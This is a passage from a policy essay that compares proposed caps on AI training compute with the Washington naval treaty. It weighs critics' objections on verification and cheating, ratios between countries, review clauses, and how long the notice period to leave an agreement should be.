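### Is arms control the wrong model?

Some critics reject compute agreements altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and limit. They point out that people can use the same model for legal work, phishing and protein design on a single day. An inspector would see no change in the equipment.

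This objection is a good one against an agreement that tries to permit civilian AI and ban military AI. It is weaker against a ceiling on training, which applies whatever people plan to do with the model. But the ceiling would also prevent useful models. The cruiser limits took some work away from shipyards, while a limit on AI could delay advances in medicine and much of the economy. Supporters of a cap have to show that the danger justifies these losses.

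Dodge and Hochberg also argue that chips, models and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yet they want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and access through cloud services. That policy also depends on knowing where chips go and who uses them. It has the advantage of not needing China's cooperation, but they acknowledge that the present controls leak. They cite a Reuters review of public tenders that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

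Their other main argument is that China would cheat while American law made the United States comply. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents. The naval record partly supports them, since Japan and Italy hid the weight of their cruisers while the United States built some of its own below the limit. But Japan's hidden tonnage was modest, and the larger problem was that the United States chose not to build all the ships it was allowed.

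The critics expect China to favour limits because it is behind, but Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg would use similar economic advantages to stay ahead, without seeking a deal.

Japan's experience suggests that Goldstein and Salib are right to worry about rank. The 60 per cent ratio angered the naval officers who later helped end the limits. A single ceiling on every country's training runs, like the "common upper limit" Japan demanded in the 1930s, would avoid an explicit ratio. Limits on the number of chips would be harder, because negotiators would have to decide how many each country could have.

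### Review and exit

The naval powers expected technology to change slowly. Article XXI of the Washington treaty required the United States to arrange a conference on technical developments as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years. A party could ask for a conference earlier if changed circumstances affected its security. All parties had to agree to any amendment. A party at war could suspend most of its obligations if it considered its naval defence affected.

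Eight years would be far too long for a fixed compute cap. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the cap would allow about 6,600 times as much effective compute at the end as at the start. If efficiency grew by half each year, it would still allow about 26 times as much.

The pace of progress can also change suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the figures OpenAI published for 13 models and found that its measure of prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. The models were tested on OpenAI's own code, so progress on other material may have been different. Even with annual reviews, a compute cap could have become badly out of date.

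A cap also needs rules for raising the limit if AI becomes safer. Finke looked at eight agreements or groups of agreements, from the Washington treaty to the Paris climate agreement, and found that none set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early. Finke recommends that a new organisation spend the first years of an AI agreement working out when developers could safely train larger models.

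| | Washington treaty | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First term | To 31 December 1936 | Five years |
| After the first term | Continues until a party ends it | Parties agree on conditions for raising the cap, extend the agreement by two years or end it |
| Notice to leave | Two years, taking effect no earlier than the end of 1936 | Four months, for extraordinary events |
| Effect of one party's notice | Ends the treaty for everyone | That party withdraws |

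Finke wrongly writes that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period. The treaty was in force for only a little over thirteen years, from August 1923 to December 1936, and Japan gave notice just over eleven years after it began.

Two years' notice was a useful warning when battleships took a long time to build. The treaty let a navy lay down a replacement three years before the old ship was due to retire, which suggests the negotiators expected construction to take about three years. If one power gave notice, the others would have about five years before it could lawfully finish a new battleship, unless it already had the right to build one.

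Finke chose a notice period of four months because the fastest construction of an advanced data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started to catch up, the members could leave in time to stay ahead. But a member planning a breakout might already have the chips and algorithms, and could start a large training run on the day its notice expired. The other members would then have four months' warning plus the length of the run. A longer notice period would give them more time to respond to a member that left, but would also delay their own exit if the threat came from outside.

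A fixed end date creates a similar problem. Finke warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could use its last months to prepare for larger runs. The Washington treaty let Japan plan the *Yamato* this way. To limit such preparation, a compute cap would have to cover much of the research behind larger runs.
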